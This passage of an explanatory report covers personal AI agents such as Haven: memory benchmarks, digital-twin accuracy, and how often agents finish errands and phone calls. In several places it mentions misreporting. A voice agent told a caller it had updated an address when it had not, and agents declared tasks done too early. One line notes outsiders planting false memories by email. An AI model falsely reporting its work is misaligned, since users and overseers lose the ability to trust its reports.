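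### Why the scores are hard to trust

Zep and Mem0 sell the systems they tested, and they disagree about Zep's score. Chhikara and colleagues ran Zep on LoCoMo and reported 66.0%, a little below both versions of Mem0. Daniel Chalef and Preston Rasmussen of Zep replied in 2025 that Mem0 had set up their software incorrectly. They first claimed a score of 84%, then corrected it to about 75%. Mem0 responded with a rerun that gave 58%. The gap between 58% and 75% for the same product on the same test is many times larger than the gap between Mem0's two versions. Buyers can learn little from such rankings until an independent tester runs all the products under the same conditions.

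Chalef and Rasmussen also criticized the test itself. *Chronos* (2026) repeats their objections that most of the material fits inside a modern context window, that the questions don't cover updated facts, and that the data contain errors. Their company had just lost on that test, but the length of the conversations and the strong results of the full-context baseline support the point about context windows.

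Grading is lenient in ways that matter more for errands than for conversation. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) reprints the grading model's instructions. An answer about an updated fact passes if it includes the new information, even alongside the old, and an answer that miscounts days by one also passes. Neither error would bother someone chatting about a holiday, but the man in the earlier example couldn't rely on an agent that phoned the shop about returning his boots a day after the deadline.

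Researchers often leave out the questions that test whether a system can detect when it has no relevant information stored. Chhikara and colleagues dropped LoCoMo's unanswerable questions because they came without reference answers. *TRACE* (2026) reports results on LongMemEval without the 30 false-premise questions. *GRAVITY* reports them separately, but 30 is a small sample. A system that gets 24 right scores 80%, but because of chance its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 63% and 90%. For an agent, inventing an answer is worse than admitting it has none. If nobody ever mentioned Ana's allergies, an agent that answers "none" will go ahead with a booking instead of asking about them.

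Newer tests focus more on changing facts. *TRACE* adds a stress test, built from LoCoMo's conversations, that consists mostly of replaced facts, contradictions and chains of revisions, on the grounds that simple recall questions obscure these cases in existing tests. *LMEB* (2026) tests embedding-based retrieval on its own. Some of its tasks require finding the whole series of updates behind the latest fact, and others require finding evidence that something remains undecided.

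Facts can also go out of date without anyone saying so. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), from November, gives the example of Mary, who books a medical check-up for May 6 and returns to the conversation on June 5. She may have attended, missed or moved the appointment, but no message has updated the record. Across five model set-ups, agents often looked up the current date and worked out that the appointment had passed, yet still wrote about it as if it were still to come. The error disappeared when the software explicitly stated how the dates related. Ordinary code can do this by calculating that May 6 was 30 days ago and putting that sentence beside the appointment.

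### What a user needs to see and correct

Even a system with excellent scores will file some things wrongly, and the user is usually the only person who can tell. Outdated facts are the easiest to spot if the app shows a date beside each one. Merged people are harder to spot because each fact looks correct by itself. If the software confuses the user's sister Ana with a colleague named Ana, the colleague's address, diet and birthday end up in the same entry as the sister's. Correcting the address won't help for long, because the next message about either woman will go into that entry too. The user needs a way to split the entry and assign each fact to the right person, and the software can do this properly only if it kept the original messages.

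Guesses stored as facts may do more lasting damage. If a man asks about cots for a friend's baby shower, an assistant may note that he is expecting a child and make odd suggestions for months. Gaertner makes this point in *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026) about a Google tool that moves memories from other assistants into Gemini. The tool's demonstration shows a "User Onboarding Memory Log" that a system compiled from passing remarks over months of chats. Gaertner argues that such a log contains more of what a system inferred people meant than of what they said. Moving the log to another company also separates its guesses from the conversations that could disprove them.

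*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory that stores objective information, beliefs and summaries separately, with each extracted item in only one place. This reduces the risk of confusing them but doesn't remove it, because a language model does the sorting and can make mistakes. An app could go further by marking every entry as "you said this", "someone else said this" or "Haven inferred this". The labels would also help protect against outsiders planting false memories by email.

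Irrelevant recall is a retrieval failure that can happen even when the stored fact is true. Suppose a user asks for a note to a client about moving Thursday's meeting. The search finds a therapy appointment at the same hour, and the draft gives it as the reason. The user wouldn't find this problem by reading through the memory in advance. Users need to see which memories went into a draft or booking before the agent sends it, and to be able to set a rule that health information never goes into work messages.

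Hello Haven lists permissions among the contents of its memory graph, but they need stricter treatment than the rest. A rule such as "ask me before spending more than $50" should not depend on appearing among 20 search results. If the search misses that rule, the agent has no spending limit, which is worse than overlooking Ana's diet when planning dinner. Ordinary software should check such rules before every action, whatever the language model has retrieved, and users should be able to see them on a separate page.

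Corrections must also reach every copy of a fact. In a design like Zep's, a wrong fact may survive in a person's description or in a summary of related entries after the user removes it, and the original message remains. Unless the software records that the user rejected the fact, it could extract it again when it later processes that message. A Haven user could test this by correcting one fact by text, asking about it in a phone call the next day, and then checking what the app has stored.

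## How closely can an AI model one person?

A memory system can record that Ana eats fish. To be useful without constant instruction, Haven must also infer what its user never stated, such as whether she wants to accept an invitation or how she would word a refusal. The name "digital twin" suggests this ability, but people use the term for three things, each with its own standard of accuracy.

### Engine models, replicas and delegates

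Engineers use the term "digital twin" for a computer model of one object, such as a jet engine, that is regularly updated with sensor readings. If the model estimates that a bearing is at 80°C, an engineer can check the figure with a thermometer. The twin is accurate if its numbers stay close to the measurements as the engine wears.

A replica answers questions as a particular person would. *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial Intelligence* describes the replicas Uare.ai sells as mirroring "how you think, speak, and make decisions". The American Bazaar reports that the company began in 2024 as Eternos, which preserved people's voices and life stories for their families. Its first client, a terminally ill man named Michael Bommer, spent 25 hours talking to it about his life. A replica is accurate if it gives the answer its owner would have given. In *Immortality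 startup Eternos pivots to a personal AI that sounds like you*, Uare.ai's founder says its replicas answer that they don't know instead of filling gaps from a general model.

Haven is closer to a delegate, which knows a person's circumstances and acts on their behalf. A delegate is accurate if it does what the user wanted. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, gives the example of an agent that can place a delivery order but can't find out which restaurant its user orders from every Friday. To find the restaurant, the agent has to search old orders, which doesn't require imitating the user.

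Some products are both replicas and delegates. Viven builds twins of employees for colleagues to consult when the employee is away, and SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Viven raises $35M to create digital twins* (2025) reports that the twins can also make decisions for those employees. Haven's pitch also combines the two. Returning a pair of boots takes an order number and the shop's rules, but writing in the user's voice means predicting the user's words, and sorting an inbox means predicting what the user would consider important. Haven needs some of a replica's abilities for those last two jobs. Researchers have tested replicas much more than delegates.

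### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments from published social science. The researchers gave a language model one participant's interview transcript and told it to answer as that person. They published their first results in November 2024 and later reran the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

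People don't always answer the same way twice, so the participants repeated the tasks two weeks later. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them the second time. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers and misses 32, its raw accuracy is 68%, but its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% figure that made the 2024 version famous was this kind of ratio.

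The newer survey results look like this, with the last column dividing each score by the participants' own 79.5%:

| Source of the predicted answers | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
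| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that uses no information about the individual scores 75% on the normalised scale, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. However, the interview added nine points of raw accuracy over demographics, and the model kept much of that gain, scoring 67.1%, when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

The interviews didn't help the model predict people's choices in economic games, where they decided how much money to share, keep or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.27 on average when it had only demographics and by 0.29 when it had the interview and survey answers. Participants who played again differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model tended to choose more like a profit-maximiser than people do, even when it had their interviews. The games are a more relevant test than the survey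 for a product that makes choices on someone's behalf, and the results were less encouraging.

### Five hundred answers and little to show for them

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Columbia University, reports much weaker results from a broader test. The researchers used a group of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. An earlier test on the same group had found a normalised accuracy of 88%, but it didn't compare the twins with simpler models. For the new paper, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full set of answers and had it complete the same studies.

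Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no relationship.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
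| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

People spent nearly two and a half hours giving the 500 answers, but the improvement in accuracy over the demographic facts was indistinguishable from chance. The answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.20 squared).

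Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics predicts 3 for both, so it misses each by one point. With the full data, it predicts 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each by one point. Knowing the order helps a company decide whom to send an advertisement, but it is of little use to Haven, which has to get one user's answer right.

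The two research teams probably disagree mainly because they asked different questions. A conversation about someone's life covers many of the same topics as a survey about religion, family and politics. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but still found the answer to about one question in ten in the transcripts. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar matters, such as hiring by algorithm. A better model alone didn't resolve the difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1.

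Later work produced better results on familiar questions. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, a twin with interview and survey data agreed with its own person 73% of the time and with a generic model 64% of the time, while twins built on demographics resembled the generic model more. The researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, which raised survey accuracy to 75.2%. To copy that method, Hello Haven would need many users' answers to the same question and permission to train on them.

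Digital twins may not need special interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built them from existing panel data, which resembles the records companies collect through loyalty schemes and repeat surveys. Their accuracy and correlation were of the same order as those of purpose-built twins. This is encouraging for an assistant that has only the ordinary records of someone's life, though purpose-built twins set a low standard.

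### Why the average can be right and the person wrong

Suppose 60 out of 100 people would accept a certain invitation. A model that predicts "yes" for 60 of them at random and "no" for the rest gets the group figure right, but on average its predictions are correct for only 52 people (36 who would accept and 16 who would decline).

Existing AI systems can describe groups without modeling any particular person in them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents one that used no interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys, about 6% of its predicted answers would have had to move to other options to match the real distribution. A company could publish a similar figure for a "digital twin" product, but it would not measure how well the product models a given customer.

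Models also tend to make predictions that are too similar across people. Peng and colleagues found that the twins varied less than the humans on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A prediction that leans towards the typical answer suits a user with typical tastes, who may conclude that the assistant knows him well, but a user with unusual habits has to correct it.

### Opinions are not decisions

A survey lists the possible answers and covers general attitudes, and a wrong answer has no consequences. An email is part of an ongoing relationship. An assistant that knows only that a man values politeness can't tell whether he wants to answer a former colleague's third request for coffee. That depends on what happened after the first two, how busy his week is and whether he ever liked the colleague.

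People also describe their own habits badly. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of invented email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices were unrelated to urgency and instead tracked the effort of writing the email. A rule based on what participants said mattered predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on their actual choices. The difference is small, and wanting a draft isn't the same as thinking an email deserves a reply. Even so, an assistant that relied on a sign-up questionnaire would start with some wrong information about its user.

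Records of daily life should be better evidence, and *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested how much they reveal. For 28 to 44 days, 42 people logged things like meals, work, shopping and moods. They also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 language models tried to predict their answers. The models averaged 34.8% accuracy with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%.

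An AI wrote about half the entries in each log to supplement the real ones, and removing the AI-written entries lowered the scores of four models by 2 to 11 points. Nobody asked people the same questions again later, so some of the models' errors may reflect people's own inconsistency. But even with a month of entries about someone's life, the best model got almost half the questions wrong, and these questions require the kind of inference a digital twin is supposed to make.

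Two other tests add reasons for caution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) used public records of people's past decisions to predict later ones, and found that the history helped more with some methods than with others. *P-ContextBench* (2026), which scatters clues about an invented person across app logs, found that models' success often varied when they repeated a task. One correct choice is therefore only limited evidence that an agent will get the same choice right again.

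### Which emails need a reply?

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) reports the closest test to Haven's inbox sorting, though it covers only one inbox. The inbox's owner labelled 231 emails in Italian and English and marked 60 as needing a reply. A system that always answered "no reply needed" would have been right 74% of the time. The most accurate system Lucca tested reached 83%, and two versions of Google's Gemma 4 language model reached about 80%.

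Two other people labelled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's answers. They agreed closely with the owner about each message's type, but their agreement on which emails needed a reply was barely better than chance. The owner had seen the models' suggestions before labelling, which may have made the systems look better than they are. The outsiders' low agreement on replies still suggests that much of what determines whether an email needs a reply isn't in the email. A more intelligent reader would not find that information there, but a system that had observed this owner for a year might have it.

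The 83% came from a simple program that weighs the words in each message and had learned from about 200 of the owner's labels. Its lead over the best language models was too small to be reliable, but the result shows that an afternoon of one person's corrections can help a simple program perform about as well as models with far more general intelligence.

### Writing in the user's voice

An AI needs more than a few corrections to imitate someone's style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models including GPT-4o five writing samples from each of about 400 ordinary authors. The imitations were fairly close for news articles and emails but poor for blogs and forum posts, where people write less formally. Adding more samples helped little.

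In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) measured how closely AI models could imitate individual bloggers, using a program that scores how likely two sets of texts are to share an author. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. The best imitations scored 0.508 against their target, lower than posts by a different blogger. The models wrote differently for different targets, but their own writing habits showed every time. Sawant tested only two open models, neither among the strongest.

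Stronger models also struggle. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six of these models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, imitate people who write product reviews, and most failed. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best until the researchers found that it had copied many sentences and phrases from the writing samples. Such copying could be worse than a bland style in an email assistant, because a line that a user wrote to comfort one friend might turn up in a message to another.

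These tests may be stricter than Haven's users need. An authorship program picks up patterns that a reader would miss, and Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier studies in which human readers failed to spot imitations. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that such programs still distinguished imitations from the real author's writing, but with less confidence for work emails than for tweets. Haven could also train a model on years of a user's sent mail, whereas these studies supplied only a handful of samples. A two-line reply to a supplier will probably pass, but a message to a sister is a much harder test because she knows how the user jokes and apologises.

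### Does a delegate need a twin at all?

Hello Haven's best answer to these results would be that an assistant doesn't have to predict 500 survey answers. It can rely on a few stable preferences, such as the user's usual restaurant, the people they always reply to and their spending limit, and ask about the rest.

Several results support this. When Peng and colleagues replaced each person's full answers with a summary about a tenth as long, the twins did about equally well. In Lucca's inbox, the best language model guessed a sender's relationship to the owner correctly 60% of the time from the text of one email. Copying the relationship from another email by the same sender was right 98.6% of the time. That works only for known senders, who sent 63% of the emails, and Lucca recommends that the agent ask about new senders.

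Asking people questions also seems to reveal things that observation misses. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of each person's survey answers as well as the log, the best score rose to 73.2%. The summary came from the same survey used to test the models, so it was unusually relevant. A real assistant would have to discover which questions to ask.

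The form of the question also matters. *PersonaMail* (2026) found that people often don't know what they want from an email until they have gone through some versions of it. Showing the user a draft reply may therefore get a more reliable answer than asking what tone to take.

Knowing when to offer help is harder than the argument implies. Zhang and colleagues also asked ten models to pick out the moments when a person wanted help. None of the models was newer than the Qwen3.6 series or from the current top tier. Participants had wanted help at 111 of 254 moments. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of offers that were welcome with the share of welcome moments that the model caught. The best score without photographs was 70.5%, but offering help every time would have scored 61%. The models' reasons for offering help matched the participants' reasons less than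 40% of the time. Most of these ten models would have either interrupted users too often or missed too many moments when they wanted help, though newer models may do better.

How often to interrupt is itself a personal preference. Lucca expresses it as a cost:

cost = c × missed emails + unneeded tasks + 0.5 × unneeded drafts + junk left in the inbox

A missed email is one that needed a reply or a task but that the agent ignored, and c is how many times worse the owner considers a missed email than an unneeded task. The simple program missed 12 emails out of 68, created 2 unneeded tasks and 7 unneeded drafts, and left 4 pieces of junk. The smaller Gemma 4 model missed 3, but it created 19 unneeded tasks and 21 unneeded drafts and left 40 pieces of junk. If c is 5, the program's total penalty is 69.5 and Gemma's is 84.5, where lower is better. If c is 10, the program's is 129.5 and Gemma's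 is 99.5. With so few emails the difference could be chance, but the example shows that one number about the user can change which system suits that user better.

Asking the owner doesn't prevent mistakes in cases the agent fails to flag as uncertain. Lucca tried a rule that consulted the owner whenever the simple program labelled an email both as junk and as needing action. The rule raised five questions and caught 3 of the 12 missed emails. The other nine showed no such conflict, so the agent would have ignored them without asking. Combining the rule with a program less likely to dismiss emails cut the misses to four, but left more than 30 junk emails for the owner to clear.

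## How does a personal agent carry out tasks, and how often does it succeed?

Once an agent has correctly worked out that the user wants to return the boots, it still has to get the refund. Hello Haven has not published how often Haven finishes a job, but results from other agents give a rough idea. On the 2026 tests closest to Haven's work, the best systems completed between about half and four fifths of the tasks. An agent with that success rate is useful, but its owner still has to check its work.

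### The loop behind an errand

When the man texts that his boots are too small, the language model turns his message into a specific goal: getting a refund, not an exchange, before the shop's deadline. It then drafts a plan, which usually has to change as the agent finds new information, such as a shop policy that requires a phone call to return sale items. The agent therefore works in a loop, choosing each step only after reading the result of the previous one.

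For some steps the agent uses a connector, which takes a precise request, such as "messages from this shop since Tuesday", and returns data in a fixed form. Many shops offer no connector, so the agent has to operate their websites. Hello Haven opened an experimental browser agent for this to all users in May. In *MyPCBench*, the test of agents on a personal computer, an agent receives a screenshot and replies with a click, a keystroke, a scroll or a typed command, then gets a new screenshot. The test software keeps a written list of everything the agent has done, but only the 20 most recent screenshots. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or given up, or after 100 calls to the model. The best model took about 46 steps per task.

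An agent should get the user's approval before it takes some actions. According to *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), Meta's personal agent, Muse, asks permission before it sends messages or makes purchases, and OpenAI's agents, called dots, return decisions that need human judgement to the user. *Avatar Intelligence* predicts that users will gradually move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Until then, the wording of the agent's requests matters a lot. A user can answer "Return the boots for an $89 refund?" in five seconds, but can't judge "May I continue?" without being told what the agent will do next.

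Many errands also involve waiting. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests long-term assistants in a setting where new information becomes available each day and the agent decides "what, if anything, is useful to do". The agent can save a "watchpoint", a condition to monitor later. After Saturday's call about the boots, an agent could set one for any email containing the return number and do nothing more until Monday. The agent is also instructed to get confirmation before making any commitment that is irreversible or depends on the user's preferences.

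Finally, the software records the outcome, and it shouldn't rely on the model's own report. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI customer service by phone, describes an agent that told a caller it had updated a shipping address when it had not used any tool to do so. If the software had saved that statement to memory, later steps would have been based on a change that never happened. It is safer to record the shop's confirmation, such as a return number or an email.

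### Choosing a model for each step

The orchestration layer is the software that decides which model and which tools handle each part of a task. It has to weigh quality against price and speed. One simple rule is to pick the model with the lowest value of:

price + chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose a small model costs 0.1 cents per step and fails 5% of the time, while a large one costs 1.2 cents per step and fails 3% of the time. A misfiled newsletter annoys the user about as much as losing perhaps 1 cent, while a botched refund request costs the user $5.

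| Step | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| File a newsletter | 0.15 cents | 1.23 cents |
| Request the refund | 25.1 cents | 16.2 cents |

The small model should file the newsletter and the large one should request the refund. Making this choice is difficult because the software has to estimate the failure rates from the request, before any model has tried it.

Published routers, the programs that make this choice, can save a lot of money. *LLMRank* (2025) reports a router whose answers were 1.8% worse than those of a late-2023 version of GPT-4, at about a twelfth of the cost. Those models are old, but newer work also supports routing. *LLMRouter* (2026) found that always calling the largest model cost the most and gave mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the requests that the largest one failed. No router it tested was best at every balance of cost and quality.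 RouterDC, for example, ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted, but tenth out of eleven when cost mattered most.

These results support the idea behind Haven's orchestration, but they don't show that having more than 500 models and technologies matters. Routing helps only where models differ in what they get right, and after the first few good models, adding another seldom helps much. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a large comparison of routing methods, used 33 models: 20 small ones to test quality alone and 13 leading ones to test quality against cost. Each extra model is also one more that the router can choose wrongly and that the company has to retest after every update.

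A router most needs evidence about which model succeeds at which job. On its smaller test sets, *LLMRank*'s router had too little data to learn from and tended to default to the strongest single model. Hello Haven may face the same problem, because a few thousand users produce plenty of emails to sort but few disputed refunds. The company also learns from a refund only if someone records whether the money arrived.

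### What happens on a phone call

Google demonstrated an early version of this service, called Duplex, in 2018. It phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings, with an occasional "um" to sound natural. Google kept the conversations narrow. In 2019 the company told The New York Times that human callers started about a quarter of the calls and stepped into about 15% of those Duplex started.

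When a personal agent calls a shop, it often reaches a recorded menu first. The agent has to match an option such as "for returns, press 3" to its goal and send the right keypad tone. It may then have to wait on hold, which costs money if the speech model stays on the line. *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) gives a price of eight cents a minute for the voice model of SpaceXSI, the company formerly called xAI. At that price, 40 minutes on hold would cost $3.20. A cheaper program could listen during the hold and start the speech model when a person answers, but it would have to distinguish a live voice from recorded messages.

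The agent has to recognise the clerk's words, which is harder over the telephone because an ordinary line carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. Most misheard words do no harm, but a wrong digit in a return number can ruin the errand. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), Zhong and Bezzam compared two speech recognisers that each got about 10% of words wrong. One preserved 87% of exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other 79%. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) found that voice agents on simulated phone lines misheard about one spoken credential in six. An agent should therefore read the return number back to the clerk and compare it with the later email.

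The agent also has to judge when the clerk has finished speaking. If it waits for a long silence, it seems slow, but if it answers at the first pause, it interrupts a clerk who is looking for the next digit. It must also ignore an "mm-hmm" and remarks meant for someone else. Ray and colleagues describe an agent that stops mid-sentence to reply "Sure, take your time" when a caller says "Give me a moment" to another person. They tested three systems, all from late 2025 or early 2026. OpenAI's answered every caller but also responded to nearly all the sounds it should have ignored. Google's missed almost a third of the caller's turns, and xAI's interrupted callers nearly once per turn.

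### Two ways to build a voice

The call about the boots used a chained design, in which separate models recognise speech, write the reply and read it aloud. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* calls this design "cascaded". Each stage adds delay and passes on its mistakes, and the transcript leaves out the clerk's tone. A direct, or speech-to-speech, model takes in and produces sound without a transcript in between.

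Some systems mix the two. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a family of conversational voice models in July. GPT-Live-1, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, passes reasoning and tool use to a separate model. It can keep the conversation going while the other model works out the answer.

The main reason for all this effort is to reduce delay. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* says that conversation benefits from delays of less than half a second. The same article reports that raising OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased the time it took to produce audio from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds, and its score on spoken reasoning questions from 71.8% to 96.6%. Newer models have reduced this tradeoff. Artificial Analysis measured a delay of 0.39 seconds for Google's Gemini 4 Live at a high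 reasoning setting, with a score of 98.3% on the same kind of question. Looking something up in the user's records adds more time, so an agent should find the order number before it dials.

Nobody has shown which design completes more calls. *𝜏-voice*, a post by Sierra, the customer-service company behind the test, says Sierra's software can run both designs but that the company has not yet published a direct comparison. The chained design suits a company that buys parts from many suppliers, because it can replace one part without changing the others. The chained design also lets ordinary software check the written reply before anyone hears it, for instance to stop the agent from reading out a card number. Hello Haven has not said which design it uses.

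### Ten steps at 99%

Long errands fail more often than short ones even if every step is quite reliable. If each step succeeds with probability p and the errand has n steps, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 46 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never fixes a mistake, but real agents do fix some. If an agent that gets 95% of its steps right notices and fixes half of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 97.5%, and it finishes a ten-step errand 78% of the time instead of 60%. Mistakes also come in groups, because one bad choice, such as the wrong order, spoils every later step.

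The best model in *MyPCBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, fully solved 55.4% of its tasks in an average of about 46 steps, which would correspond to a success rate of roughly 98.7% per step. Across all six models tested, about three quarters of failures involved declaring the task done too early or never opening a required application. More accurate clicking would not fix either problem, but a checklist of what must be true at the end might, if the software verified each item.

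### One success is not reliability

A user who delegates the same errand every week cares more about whether the agent succeeds every time than whether it can do the errand at all. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 35% chance of succeeding ten weeks in a row. The user won't know which weeks it failed, so they have to check every week.

Bhosale and colleagues ran each of their tasks five times and estimated how often a system would succeed in all of three attempts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 also show that its failures were not random:

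| Result for GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Measured | If every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 43% | 43% |
| Succeeds at least once in three | 66% | 82% |
| Succeeds three times out of three | 21% | 8% |

Both the system's successes and its failures were more consistent than chance, because it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. This is better for users than random results, because they can learn that the agent handles restaurant bookings well and stop giving it insurance claims. It also means that retrying a failed task is unlikely to help. On a real call, retrying may make things worse, since the shop has already logged the first attempt.

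### How the best agents score

The five tests below come closest to Haven's errands:

| Test | What the agent does | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, in text | Serves customers of a shop, an airline or a telecoms company | about 85% |
| τ-Voice 2.0 | Handles customer service by phone | 82.8% |
| DuplexWorld | Helps callers with matters such as banking, travel and health, or guides them on foot | 49.0% |
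| MyPCBench | Runs errands in one person's accounts | 55.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carries out multi-step jobs on a computer | 73% |

Voice agents have improved fastest. On the first version of τ-Voice, which has 278 tasks, a call succeeds if the agent leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the caller the required information. Sierra reports that the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model released in August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model in April 2026. The current leader in the table, Phonic 1.1, is from Artificial Analysis' list for the second version of the test, where it ranks ahead of Gemini 4 Live (75.0%) and GPT-Live-1 (74.5%). The two versions may not be equally hard, but OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 35% with realistic audio on the first and 38.8% on the second, so an easier test probably doesn't explain most of the rise. The text score of 85% is for models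 from around the end of 2025, and today's models may do better.

The low score on DuplexWorld partly reflects its age, since the best system tested was the same xAI model that led τ-Voice in April, and the newest voice models were not tested. Subject matter also made a large difference, with GPT-Realtime-2.1 completing 67% of the travel calls but only 20% of the banking calls. In the five worlds where callers phoned an institution, the more capable systems used more tools than necessary in at least half of their conversations. The excess was greatest in travel, where doing nothing was most often the right answer.

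All of these phone tests are an imperfect guide to Haven, because the AI plays the company's representative and a program plays the customer. When Haven phones a shop, it is the customer. It reads out the order number instead of having to hear it, which removes one of the most common causes of failure in the tests. But it can't check the shop's database to see whether the clerk has done what she promised. It may also have to persuade an unwilling clerk, and the tests provide little evidence of how well an AI does that. They don't cover hold queues either.

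When a personal agent calls a company, software will sometimes answer. Riley reports that SpaceXSI's voice agent answers about 20,000 customer calls a day for the satellite internet company Starlink and that, by the company's count, it resolves about 70% of them without a human, though that figure may include callers who gave up.

*MyPCBench* is the best match for errands that don't need a phone. Its researchers read 2,749 requests from a community of OpenClaw personal agent users and turned some into 184 tasks. They gave an invented user 17 web applications with years of connected records, including 2,398 emails and 402 food orders. One task is to send a colleague $100 after checking that she is in the user's contacts. Another is to work out whether the user can afford two holidays he has already booked.

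An AI grader checked each task against a list of requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 met 82% of the requirements on average, but it met all of them in only 55% of tasks. Partial completion may be of little use to someone who wants a table booked and guests invited if the agent only books the table. Success fell from 66% for tasks in one application to 36% for those in seven or more, which is bad news for a product whose main attraction is that it works across applications. More encouragingly, the model solved 82% of the tasks that required inferring a habit, such as the user's usual tip, though there were only 11 of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

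*AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent called Sai scored 73% on this test of general computer use in August, compared with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross infers that software could do about three quarters of such work without help, but the tasks in a test rarely match the work a person does in a week. Few human scores are available for comparison. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, which had different tasks, so even experienced computer users would not score 100% on every test like this.

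Stronger models may still disappoint people who expect them to work as well as a good human assistant. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models, including two of the strongest available, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees. These were office tasks, not personal errands, but Haven's customers are also likely to judge the finished job rather than how many steps went well.

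### A week with Muse

Reviewers have begun to test personal agents on their own lives. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026), Radochia describes three jobs he gave Meta's agent soon after its September launch:

| Job | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Collect news on his interests every couple of hours | Worked after a couple of messages about what to include |
| Search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics | The first list was poor, but it worked after he specified condition, sorting and type of sale |
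| Search his inbox for product offers to review | Worked, found an important email he had missed, and tracked the replies |

All three jobs succeeded, though two needed correction first. But they mostly involved finding and sorting information, where a mistake does little harm. Radochia was still unsure about letting an AI buy things for him, and he describes no purchase, return or phone call. His results support Haven's promises of briefings and inbox sorting more than its promise to run errands.

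Another writer gave Muse harder tasks involving email, credit cards, health data and children's logistics. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) reports in its headline that Muse failed at some tasks. Two reviewers are too few to estimate a success rate, and journalists are unusual users. They get far more unsolicited email than most people and have a professional reason to keep correcting an agent that a busy parent would abandon.

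### Does delegation save time?

Radochia estimated that the eBay searches had taken him 30 minutes a night. He still reads the list and decides what to buy, so the saving is somewhat smaller, but the job repeats daily and he had to explain it properly only once. Many errands are less favourable. The saving is:

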